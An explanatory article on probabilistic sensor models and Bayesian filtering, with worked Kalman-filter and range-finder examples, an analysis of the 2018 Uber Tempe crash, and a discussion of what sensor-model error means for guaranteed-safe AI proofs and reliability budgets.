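# Probabilistic Sensor Models as the Link Between Data and the State of a World Model

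## How a sensor model turns readings into knowledge of the state

For each possible state of the world, a probabilistic sensor model gives the probability of each reading a sensor could return. Engineers write it p(z|x), the probability of reading z when the true state is x. The state is the set of facts a system needs about itself and its surroundings, such as positions, speeds and which objects are present. A machine can observe very few of these facts directly. For example, a robot gets its distance from a wall only through a laser rangefinder, and the reading also depends on the wall's surface, the angle of the beam and noise in the electronics. Radar tracking, inertial navigation and mobile robotics all use sensor models to infer the state from such readings.

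A sensor model works alongside a world model, which describes the possible states and how they change, including through the system's own actions. In proposals for "guaranteed-safe AI", a verifier proves relative to a world model that an AI system meets a safety specification. These proposals need both models, because the proof does not ensure safety once the world model's state has diverged from the real one.

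### From readings to labels, or from states to readings

Much of modern perception works without a sensor model. Developers collect a large set of readings, people label each one with the correct answer, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The resulting classifier maps a camera image to a label such as "pedestrian" in one step. It is a kind of inverse sensor model, which gives the probability of a state directly from a reading, p(x|z). The sensor model p(z|x) is called a forward sensor model when the two need to be distinguished.

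The state of the world causes a sensor's readings, but a classifier has to infer the state from the readings. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, call this interpretation "anti-causal" and consider it inherently difficult because many different arrangements of the world can produce the same image, so the image alone cannot settle which of them did. It is easier to pose the forward question of what a rangefinder will return, and how often, if a wall stands 10 m away. The answer depends on physics and electronics, and it stays the same whether walls are common or rare.

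A classifier's output depends on both the sensor's behavior and how often each object appeared in the training data. A developer who wants to use the classifier where those frequencies differ must know how the two were combined to correct for the change. A forward model describes only the sensor's behavior, so the object frequencies stay separate until Bayes' rule combines the two.

### Bayes' rule on a yes/no question

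The combining rule is Bayes' rule:

p(x|z) = p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

Here p(x) is the prior, the probability of each state before the reading arrives, and p(x|z) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. Once the reading is fixed, p(z|x) is a function of the state alone, which statisticians call the likelihood. The denominator p(z) is the sum of p(z|x) p(x) over all possible states. It only rescales the result so that the posterior probabilities add up to one.

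Suppose a detector monitors the road ahead of a vehicle and either raises an alarm or stays silent. An obstacle is present 1% of the time. The detector catches 95% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 2% of the moments when the road is clear. On average, 100 of every 10,000 moments contain an obstacle, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 9,900 are clear, and 198 of them produce a false alarm. So 95 of the 293 alarms are real, and the posterior probability of an obstacle given an alarm is 0.32. People tend to expect something near 0.95, which is the probability of an alarm given an obstacle.

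If the detector fires again, the old posterior becomes the new prior, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.96. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 0.48 to 1 after the first alarm and about 23 to 1 after the second. A second reading with no alarm would instead multiply the odds by 0.05/0.98 and lower the probability to 0.02.

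The second multiplication is valid only if the two alarms err independently. If the same patch of glare caused both, the second alarm adds little evidence. Ignoring such shared errors is among the most damaging mistakes in sensor modeling.

The same figures show how a classifier learns a prior from its training data. Suppose its developers trained it on a balanced set, with obstacles in half the scenes. On that set, the correct probability of an obstacle after one alarm from this detector is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.02), or 0.98. On a road where obstacles are present 1% of the time, the correct probability is 0.32, even though the sensor is the same.

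All of this still applies when the system includes a neural network. One can treat the network's label as a reading, measure how often the network gives each label for each kind of object, and use those frequencies as p(z|x). The detector in the example could well be such a network.

Weaker evidence moves the odds less, even when a test sounds impressive. In an airport security exercise from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), 1% of travelers carry a prohibited item. A simple detector flags 92% of the travelers who carry one and 8% of those who don't. Flagged travelers go on to a better screening, which flags 98% and 10% respectively. If the errors of the two tests are independent, a traveler flagged by both has a probability of only about 0.53 of carrying a prohibited item.

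### Predicting and correcting over time

Because the state changes between readings, a Bayesian filter alternates between prediction and correction. The prediction step moves the probabilities forward in time using the transition model p(x′|u, x), the probability that state x turns into x′ after action u. The correction step applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each state's predicted probability by the likelihood of the new reading and rescales the results to sum to 1. Prediction usually spreads the probability out because motion adds uncertainty, and an informative reading concentrates it again.

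*Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2006) illustrates the cycle of measurement and prediction with a robot in front of a door that is either open or closed, each with probability 0.5. The robot's sensor reports "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. One report of "open" raises the probability that the door is open to 0.75. The robot then pushes, which opens a closed door 80% of the time and leaves an open one open, so the prediction step gives 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95 before the next reading. A second report of "open" raises the probability to 0.983. The book warns against simply acting on the more likely state at that point, and compares doing so to flying on an autopilot with a 0.983 chance of not crashing.

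A Bayesian filter needs an initial distribution over states, a transition model, a sensor model, and the Markov assumption that, given the present state, past readings and actions hold no further information about the future. This assumption never holds exactly in practice. Thrun and colleagues list common violations, including people who move through the scene but are not represented in the state, errors in the map, and crude approximations of the probabilities. They report that Bayesian filters tolerate such violations surprisingly well, and advise choosing the state so that whatever it omits has nearly random effects. The advice matters because the effects of an omitted cause do not average out if it shifts many readings in the same direction.

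### The Kalman filter

With two door states, the calculation can be done by hand. With continuous quantities such as distance, the prediction step becomes an integral over all possible previous states, which generally cannot be computed exactly. The Kalman filter, which Peter Swerling and Rudolf Kalman developed around 1960, handles the important case in which the state changes linearly, the readings depend linearly on the state, and all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). The probabilities then remain Gaussian at every step, so the filter has to store only a mean and a measure of spread.

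Consider a vehicle whose current estimate puts an obstacle 20.00 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. It carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, with Gaussian noise of 0.03 m. The lidar reads 20.12 m. The difference between the reading that arrived and the reading that the filter predicted is the innovation, here 0.12 m. The filter moves its estimate by a fraction of the innovation, and that fraction is the Kalman gain:

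K = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.03²) = 0.0100 / 0.0109 = 0.92

The new estimate is 20.00 + 0.92 × 0.12 = 20.11 m. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is (1 − 0.92) times the old variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.029 m. This is slightly smaller than the lidar's noise because the earlier estimate still contributes a little. If the lidar's noise had been 0.30 m, the gain would have been 0.10 and the estimate would have moved by only about 0.01 m.

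Next the vehicle drives 1.00 m forward. If its odometry is accurate to 0.05 m, the prediction step puts the obstacle at 19.11 m and widens the standard deviation to 0.058 m, so the gain for the next lidar reading is 0.79. A new reading gets less weight when the prediction is more certain.

For states with several components, the same calculation uses matrices. In the notation of *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026), F carries the old state into the new one, B converts the control input u into a change of state, and H picks out what the sensor measures. Q and R are the covariances (the matrix form of variance) of the motion noise and the sensor noise.

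| Step | Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | state | x⁻ = F x̂ + B u |
| Predict | covariance | P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q |
| Correct | gain | K = P⁻Hᵀ (H P⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ |
| Correct | state | x̂′ = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻) |
| Correct | covariance | P′ = (I − K H) P⁻ |

Unlike the single-number version, the matrix form can correct quantities that no sensor measures. Chiani and colleagues give the example of a robot moving along a straight line at an estimated 4 m/s, with a sensor that reports only the robot's position every half second. The filter predicts a position of 2.0 m, but the sensor reads 1.8 m. The filter then lowers the position estimate to 1.81 m and the speed estimate to 3.92 m/s, because a robot that has covered less ground than predicted has probably been moving more slowly.

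Their derivation also shows that the filter is the best linear unbiased estimator for any zero-mean noise of known covariance, but gives the full posterior only when the noise and the initial error are Gaussian. If they aren't, a standard deviation of 0.029 m still describes the typical size of the error, but it doesn't determine how often an error of 0.2 m will occur, and safety usually depends on rare large errors. Real rangefinders produce readings far outside what a Gaussian would predict, which is why the usual model of one laser beam mixes four kinds of error.

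A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent a belief divided among several separate states. Thrun and colleagues give the example of a robot that senses one of three identical doors in a corridor and should then consider three places about equally likely. Particle filters can represent such beliefs because they keep a large set of guesses about the state. They move each guess according to the transition model, weight it by the likelihood p(z|x) of the new reading, and then draw a fresh set in which heavily weighted guesses appear more often. The computation required can grow steeply with the number of state variables. Gammelli and colleagues note that many robots use a particle filter or a grid of possible positions while they are lost, and switch to a Kalman filter once one hypothesis is clearly the most likely.

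### Flickering labels in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions from its logs. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away.

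The software sorted every object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted an object's path from the typical goal of its class (a vehicle in a lane follows the lane) and from its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using those earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as standing still. These rules produced the following sequence for the woman in Tempe.

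| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighboring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between standing still and the neighboring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighboring lane |
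| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road the whole time, and investigators could later reconstruct her path from the car's sensor records. Jha and colleagues attribute the failure to a limited model of the world and a method of fusing sensor data that "pays no attention to the prior state of the model". In terms of Bayes' rule, the software discarded its prior every time an object's label changed.

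A Bayesian filter would hold position, velocity and type together in the state. A surprising label would shift some probability from "vehicle" to "bicycle" without discarding several seconds of evidence about her motion. The motion would also be evidence about the type, because bicycles mostly move with traffic and people on foot mostly cross it. Jha and colleagues suggest running both hypotheses side by side and favoring the one that better predicts where the object appears next. In every frame, her sideways movement would have been evidence for "pedestrian", whatever label the classifier gave.

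Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 version, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and the new version contained many other changes, so the improvement is hard to credit to this one.

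Uber's designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and even a proper filter would have been slow to recognize such a crossing if its transition model treated it as nearly impossible. Much of what NTSB criticized was outside perception. The software delayed braking for one second after it recognized the emergency, Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, was looking down until about a second before impact. NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it faulted the company for an inadequate safety culture.

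### Where the trust moves

Using Bayesian inference instead of a classifier's verdict still requires trusting the sensor model p(z|x), the prior (which, after the first step, includes the transition model) and the inference algorithm. The posterior is right if all three are right, but an error in any of them can make it precise but wrong.

The lidar example shows how easily this happens. In the Kalman filter, the reading z affects the corrected state but not the corrected covariance. Had the lidar returned 25.00 m instead of 20.12 m, perhaps because the pulse missed the obstacle and hit something behind it, the filter would have moved its estimate to 24.59 m and still reported a standard deviation of 0.029 m. The innovation would have been 5 m, when the filter's own variances imply about 0.10 m. Only that discrepancy would have revealed the error, and only if another part of the system checked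 for it.

Errors can also come from the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a state that has zero prior probability, or that was left out of the model, keeps probability zero no matter what the sensors return. The inference algorithm can introduce errors even when every model is correct, for instance when it uses a single Gaussian to represent the three likely places in the corridor.

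*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) lists the conditions for a textbook Kalman filter: correct motion and measurement models, and noise that is Gaussian, centered on zero, unrelated from one moment to the next and independent of the initial error, with covariances that match the true ones. Chiani and colleagues assume perfectly known matrices in their derivation but observe that engineers usually tune Q and R empirically, often by adjusting them until the innovations look right. They add that if R is too large or Q too small, the filter may respond slowly or diverge from the truth.

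Separating the sensor model from the prior still seems worthwhile because engineers can test each assumption on its own. They can measure the lidar's noise without driving anywhere and debate the prior without touching the lidar, whereas a classifier gives them only an overall error rate.

The filter also provides a continuous check, on which Jha and colleagues build their whole architecture. Small prediction errors indicate that the world is developing as the model predicts, and large ones indicate a faulty sensor, a faulty interpretation or a real surprise on the road. Their paper is conceptual and does not test the idea, and they point out its main gap. If a perception system cannot detect red cars, the world model will leave them out and predict readings without them, and those predictions will appear correct until the vehicle hits a red car. To catch faults of this kind, they would rely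 on testing before deployment, in simulated scenes whose true contents the testers know.

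## What a safety guarantee requires of the sensor model

Testing can find failures, but it can't reliably quantify the ones it missed. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) therefore want developers of high-risk AI systems to supply proofs of safety. They group several earlier proposals under the name guaranteed-safe AI. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and might require that a vehicle never hit a pedestrian. If the verifier can't prove that the system always meets the specification relative to the world model, it may instead prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

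The sensor model is part of the world model. In the formal definition, an AI system chooses each action based on its past observations, so a proof about its actions has to cover the observations it will receive. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of joint probability distributions over the next state and observation.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

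| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps built with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that a formal proof ties to the laws of physics |
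| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

One system can mix levels. The authors remark that "you may want to model your sensors with Level 5", although that rigor is out of reach for social phenomena. This is an optimistic view of sensors, and it doesn't fit the levels well, because Level 5 has no world model. Taken literally, it would require the vehicle to be safe whatever its lidar returned, so the vehicle could never rely on a lidar reading to decide to keep driving. They seem to mean something closer to Level 4, where the sensor model would be a simplified description that provably includes every behavior the underlying physics allows.

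### How an error in the sensor model reaches the guarantee

Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes and the world model is exact except for its sensor model. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, can measure the gap between the real sensor and the modeled one. If a lidar overshoots by more than a meter in 0.3% of readings and the model gives this a probability of 0.1%, the distance is at least 0.002. Let ε be an upper bound on this distance in every state.

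Two distributions within ε of each other share at least 1 − ε of their probability. One can therefore draw a real reading and a modeled reading jointly, so that the two are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. Now run the real system and the modeled one side by side from the same starting state and draw their readings this way. As long as the readings agree, the system takes the same actions in both runs, and both runs can move to the same next state. After n readings, the two histories are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A collision can occur in one run and not the other only if the histories have parted, so the probability of a collision, or of any other event over those n steps, differs by at most

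1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a bound of this form for Markov chains and noted that it extends to systems that choose actions. They also showed that no smaller bound holds in general, by comparing a process that never fails with one that fails with probability ε at each step. After n steps, the two processes' probabilities of having failed differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

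The same formula appears in a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues. They write that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As the derivation above shows, ε measures error in the model, so a detector that misses 5% of obstacles doesn't invalidate the proof if the sensor model also gives a 5% miss rate. The limit must also hold in every state and after every possible history. A sensor model that is accurate on average over a test drive may be far off in fog, and an hour of fog would include many readings with that larger error.

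### What a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sets four levels of reliability. The second strictest requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for a function that runs continuously. A sensor that takes 10 readings a second takes 36,000 an hour. Even if the sensor model could account for all the permitted failures, its failure probability per reading, ε, could be at most 10⁻⁷/36,000, or about 3 × 10⁻¹². Aviation sets a similar kind of limit for satellite navigation, where the probability is called integrity risk.

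The lidar from the earlier example is modeled as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.03 m. If the real lidar had the same noise plus a small constant bias b, the total variation distance between the model and the real sensor would be about 0.4 b/0.03. A bias of 2 × 10⁻¹³ m, several hundred times smaller than an atom, would then use up the budget.

Nobody can calibrate a lidar that well, but safety doesn't require it, because such a bias won't cause a crash. The bound is so strict because it covers every possible event, including harmless ones. For safety, the model only has to avoid understating the probability of readings that lead to accidents. A more modest aim is to name one bad event, such as the lidar reporting a clear road when an obstacle is ahead, and show by trials that it happens in fewer than 3 × 10⁻¹² of readings.

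If the event had probability ε, the chance of not seeing it in N independent readings would be about e^(−Nε). This falls to 5% when N reaches 3/ε, or about 10¹² readings, which would take about 3,400 years at 10 readings a second. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same requirement in hours. Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure for 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10⁷ hours for 99%.

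Butler and Finelli did this arithmetic for flight software at NASA decades ago, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which at 10 inputs a second allows 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. They calculated that a test would be expected to take more than a million years on one copy of the system, or 114 years on 10,000 copies.

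A fair objection is that lidars are much cheaper than flight computers, and that 10,000 of them running in parallel would get through 3 × 10⁷ hours in about four months. For a single named event this might be affordable. But Ladkin lists conditions that such a trial has to meet, and they are hard to satisfy at this scale:

- The trials must be independent. Ten thousand lidars of one design share its flaws, and if they run in the same region they also share its weather.
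- The conditions must match future use exactly. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.
- Failure detection must be perfect. Someone has to know whether an obstacle was really there for each of 10¹² readings, using a reference that itself errs far less often than once in 10¹².

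Even a trial that met all of these would cover only one event, averaged over the trial's conditions, but the bound needs a limit in every state. An ordinary test also cannot reveal that a model is over budget. Bian and Abate show that someone who watches one of two processes, picked by a coin toss, can guess which one with probability at most one half plus half their total variation distance. An hour of readings would allow a correct guess at most 50.000005% of the time if the model were at the limit of the budget, and at most 50.00005% if it were ten times over.

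### What evidence from outside the trials can add

Knowledge from other sources can shorten the trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adapts a method called conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles. Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior over a failure rate, but they may be able to justify a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The method considers every prior consistent with this statement and gives the least favorable result.

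With no failures observed, the least favorable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁸ and the other 10% just above the limit of 10⁻⁷. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ then takes about 8 × 10⁶ failure-free hours, or 950 years. This is only loosely comparable with the classical 3,400 years, because the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the rate is below the limit, while the classical 95% describes how often the test would mislead. The reduction in test time comes entirely from the initial 90%, which someone had to justify by other means.

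In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. They found that an assessor who uses such logs conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A sensor model is particularly vulnerable to this problem because false alarms and misses are different entries in p(z|x) and have opposite effects on braking.

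Data alone therefore can't establish a sensor model well enough for a guarantee at 10⁻⁷ per hour. The structure of the system can make up the difference. Suppose a vehicle carries two sensors, and each overlooks an obstacle in one reading out of a million. At 10 readings a second, a failure-free trial of a few days could support that figure for each sensor. If their errors are independent, both overlook the same obstacle once in 10¹² readings, which meets the target. But the guarantee then depends on independence, which is as hard to verify by experiment as the target failure rate itself. Butler and Finelli made this argument about separately written versions of the same program, and concluded that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

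Physics can also contribute to the sensor model. The speed of light determines when an echo from 20 m away can arrive, even if the data happen to be misleading. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physical laws don't specify initial conditions, which have to be observed. For a lidar, these include what the objects on the road are made of and how much light they reflect.

### Proving safety for a whole set of sensor models

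The remaining option is to be deliberately pessimistic. The designer specifies a set of distributions for each state, rather than one, and requires the proof to hold for all of them. If the real sensor is in the set, the guarantee holds, and the designer doesn't need a single distribution that matches it to within 3 × 10⁻¹². The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows this, and they recommend the same approach for human behavior, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and interpretably.

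In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) built such a set for a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle. They estimated the probability of detection as a function of the distance to the obstacle, in three steps.

1. They divided the distance into bins.
2. In each bin, they replaced the observed detection frequency with a confidence interval. To have 95% confidence in 40 bins at once, each interval needs a confidence of 99.875%.
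3. They widened each interval, because the detection probability also changes within a bin. To estimate by how much, they fitted a smooth curve to all the data and measured how far it rises or falls across the bin.

A model checker, which computes the probability of an outcome over all the paths a system can take, then found the lowest and highest probabilities of stopping in time that the intervals allow. Narrow bins contain few data points and so have wide confidence intervals, while the intervals for wide bins need more widening in the third step.

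One test of the method used a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The sensor model was built from 181,000 detection results. The car crashed in 330 of 500 separate braking runs, each starting 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The range computed from the intervals contained the true crash probability at every bin width tested. A simpler model that used the observed frequencies directly missed the true probability at every bin width, so a proof based on that model would have been wrong.

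When a set of sensor models is too broad, its worst member makes a safe system look dangerous, and the designer must slow the vehicle down or give up on the proof. In a companion experiment with an artificial detector, Cleaveland and colleagues describe their own bounds as "quite conservative" for wide bins. A set that includes every conceivable sensor leads back to Level 5, where the readings are useless.

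The guarantee also assumes that the widening in the third step is at least as large as the real variation within each bin, and Cleaveland and colleagues say only that this largely held in their case studies. The intervals don't cover differences between the simulator and a real road. They also couldn't meet the budget of the previous example with this much data. Even if the network had been right all 181,000 times, the upper end of a 95% interval for its error rate would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is about six million times the budget for a single reading.

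### Letting the evidence choose the set

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to decide which models belong in the set. It calls each complete candidate description of the world a theory, and a theory for a robot would include the robot's sensor model. Each theory has a prior and assigns a probability to a proposed action causing harm. A guardrail blocks the action if this probability is above a threshold under any theory that is still plausible.

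Which theories count as plausible depends on a number α. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The proof relies on the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set, and the highest harm probability in the set is always at least as high as the true one. The data need not be independent. If they are, a single cautious theory is eventually enough, but the result doesn't specify how much data that takes.

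The required α can be very small. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly picks one of ten actions, and the episode ends in an explosion if the reward exceeds a limit. There are 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a guarantee with δ = 1% needs an α below about 10⁻⁵. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler rule that averages the harm probability over all theories.

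All of this assumes that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. The experiment satisfies this assumption because the program draws the true theory from the same 1,024 candidates. With a real sensor, we can't be sure that it holds. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to it in relative entropy. They offer this as a substitute in their convergence result, but it doesn't carry over to the bound on harm.

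For example, suppose every theory on the list gives the lidar Gaussian noise, but in reality one pulse in a thousand misses the obstacle and returns from 5 m behind it. As data accumulate, the posterior settles on the Gaussian that fits best overall, which has a standard deviation of about 0.16 m. Under that theory, a 5 m error is about thirty standard deviations out and practically never happens. The other theories that remain plausible are nearly identical, so even the most cautious one assigns such an error almost no probability. More data of the same kind only makes the posterior more certain, as is typical of misspecification. Bengio and colleagues list deriving bounds from partial theories as an open problem. Such bounds might remove the need for one theory that gets everything right.

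## Writing a sensor model for a range finder

A single Gaussian is a poor sensor model for a lidar that sometimes misses obstacles, because it gives those misses almost no probability. For laser rangefinders and sonar, engineers often start with the beam model, which combines several distributions, one for each way a reading can arise. Thrun and colleagues give its textbook form. Sonar times an echo of sound instead of light, and its beam spreads into a cone.

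### Four causes of a reading

The beam model first computes an expected range, z*, from a map of the fixed objects and the state, which is the robot's position and heading. Ray casting follows a straight line from the sensor through the map until it meets an object, and z* is the length of that line. A perfect sensor would return z* every time if the map were accurate and the building contained nothing unmapped.

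Real readings differ from z* for several reasons, and the model gives each one its own distribution over the readings between zero and the sensor's maximum range, z_max.

| Cause | Probability density of reading z |
|---|---|
| Hit: the beam reflects off the mapped object | p_hit = exp(−(z − z*)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) |
| Short: something that is not on the map blocks the beam | p_short = λe^(−λz) / (1 − e^(−λz*)) for z ≤ z*, otherwise 0 |
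| Maximum: no echo comes back | p_max = 1 at z = z_max, otherwise 0 |
| Random: the reading has no known explanation | p_rand = 1/z_max |

The sensor model is their weighted average, with weights that sum to one:

p(z|x) = w_hit p_hit + w_short p_short + w_max p_max + w_rand p_rand

The model uses an exponential for short readings because near objects hide far ones. If two people are equally likely to stand in the beam, the sensor measures the nearer one whenever that person is there, but measures the farther one only when the nearer one is absent.

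Suppose the expected range is 3 m, the hit noise σ is 0.05 m, the maximum range is 5 m and the exponential rate λ is 0.5 per meter. The weights are 0.8 for hits, 0.1 for short readings and 0.05 each for maximum and random readings. A reading of 3.02 m has density 0.8 × 7.37 from the Gaussian plus 0.05 × 0.2 from the random part, or about 5.9. The exponential for short readings adds nothing because the reading lies beyond the expected range. At 1.5 m the Gaussian is practically zero, and the exponential and random parts give 0.1 × 0.304 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.04. These are densities per meter, so they can exceed one, and Bayes' rule uses only their ratios between states.

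Suppose the robot can't tell whether the wall is 3 m or 3.5 m away, and a person steps into the beam at 1.5 m. The reading holds almost no information about the wall. A Gaussian alone would still favor the 3 m wall by a factor of about 10¹⁵², because 1.5 m is closer to 3 m than to 3.5 m, while the mixture favors it by a factor of 1.05.

The drawback of the mixture is that good readings count for less. A reading of 3.02 m favors the nearer wall by a factor of about 250 under the mixture and about 10²⁰ under the Gaussian. A factor of 250 is still enough when readings arrive several times a second.

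The model treats maximum readings more crudely. In the example, a reading of 5 m has probability 0.05 whether the wall is 2 m or 4 m away, so it doesn't change the filter's estimate. This would be right if the sensor missed all surfaces equally often, but lasers tend to fail on black surfaces, and some also fail in bright sunlight. Sonar fails on smooth walls at an angle, which deflect the sound like a mirror. Surface material is a nuisance variable here, and Thrun and colleagues remark that robotic mapping commonly ignores it "for no particular reason". A single miss rate averages over pale walls and black cars, so it understates how often the sensor misses the cars.

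A laser scan contains hundreds of beams. The model multiplies their densities, which exaggerates the evidence when neighboring beams share a cause of error.

### Fitting the parameters

Thrun and colleagues consider it acceptable to set the parameters by hand, adjusting them until the curve looks right. They also show how to fit them to data. They drove a robot through an office and collected 10,000 readings each from a sonar and a laser, all with an expected range between 2.9 and 3.1 m. Most readings from both sensors were close to the expected range. The sonar often failed to detect anything and returned its maximum of 5 m, while the laser was more accurate but occasionally returned a false range.

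The difficulty in fitting is that nobody knows which cause produced which reading. If the causes were known, each weight would be the share of readings with that cause, and σ would be the typical error of the hits. If the parameters were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each cause for each reading. Expectation maximization alternates between the two calculations:

1. Choose starting values for the parameters.
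2. For each reading, multiply the weight of each cause by its density and divide by the sum over all four causes. The result is the probability that this cause produced the reading. For the 1.5 m reading above, it is 75% for an unexpected object and 25% for a random reading.
3. Set each weight to the average of these probabilities over all readings. Set σ to the root-mean-square difference between z and z*, counting each reading in proportion to its probability of being a hit. Set λ to the sum of the "short" probabilities divided by the sum of the same probabilities times z.
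4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, which usually takes about a dozen rounds.

The procedure in the book needs two corrections. Step 2 leaves out the weights, as if all four causes were equally common. Given only genuine hits with the noise in the example, it would attribute about 5% of them to random errors, and further rounds would not correct this. *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* (De Laet, De Schutter and Bruyninckx, 2008) includes the weights. The formula for λ also does not account for short readings stopping at z*. In the example, genuine short readings average 1.14 m, so the formula would give a λ of 0.88 instead of 0.5.

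In the fitted curves, the Gaussian widens with distance for both sensors, so a single σ for all ranges would be too large up close and too small far away. Short and random readings were also fairly common.

Even when the model fits well, its parameters reflect more than the sensor. The fitting procedure compares each reading with a range computed from the map and the robot's estimated position, so errors in either end up in σ. The weights depend on how many people walked through that office while the data was recorded. And 10,000 readings are far too few to check whether errors are as rare as a budget of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour requires.

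### Deriving the mixture from physical assumptions

The exponential for short readings needs more justification than the argument about two people. De Laet and colleagues point out that it follows if the beam has the same chance of meeting an unexpected object in every stretch of its path, however many objects that implies. They considered this unrealistic, since a room contains a limited number of people and a few are more likely than many. They replaced it with four explicit assumptions:

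- The probability that n unmapped objects lie along the beam is (1 − p)pⁿ, where p is the probability that there is at least one.
- Each object is equally likely to be anywhere between the sensor and its maximum range.
- The objects' positions are independent of one another.
- The measurement noise is Gaussian with mean zero.

An object blocks the view of the wall only if it stands in front of it, which has probability z*/z_max. Summing over all possible numbers of objects gives the probability p′ that at least one does so. It satisfies

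p′/(1 − p′) = (z*/z_max) × p/(1 − p).

The odds of a blocked beam therefore grow in proportion to the distance of the wall. The sensor measures the nearest blocking object, and the density of a blocked reading at distance z, for z up to z*, is

p(1 − p) / (z_max [1 − (1 − z/z_max)p]²).

In the example, hits have weight 0.8 and short readings 0.1, so p′ is 0.1/0.9, or 11%, at 3 m, which corresponds to p = 0.17. With the same p, the chance of a blocked beam is 4% for a wall at 1 m and 16% for a wall at 4.5 m. The textbook model would use a weight of 0.1 at all of these distances, so it would overestimate the number of people in front of near walls and underestimate the number in front of far ones.

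The derivation also removes a parameter, because p determines both how often the beam is blocked and at what distances. The density of blocked readings falls off quadratically with distance instead of exponentially. The derivation also explains the sudden drop at z* that both models have. De Laet and colleagues neglected the sensor's noise on blocked readings to obtain a closed formula, and without this approximation the curve would be smooth.

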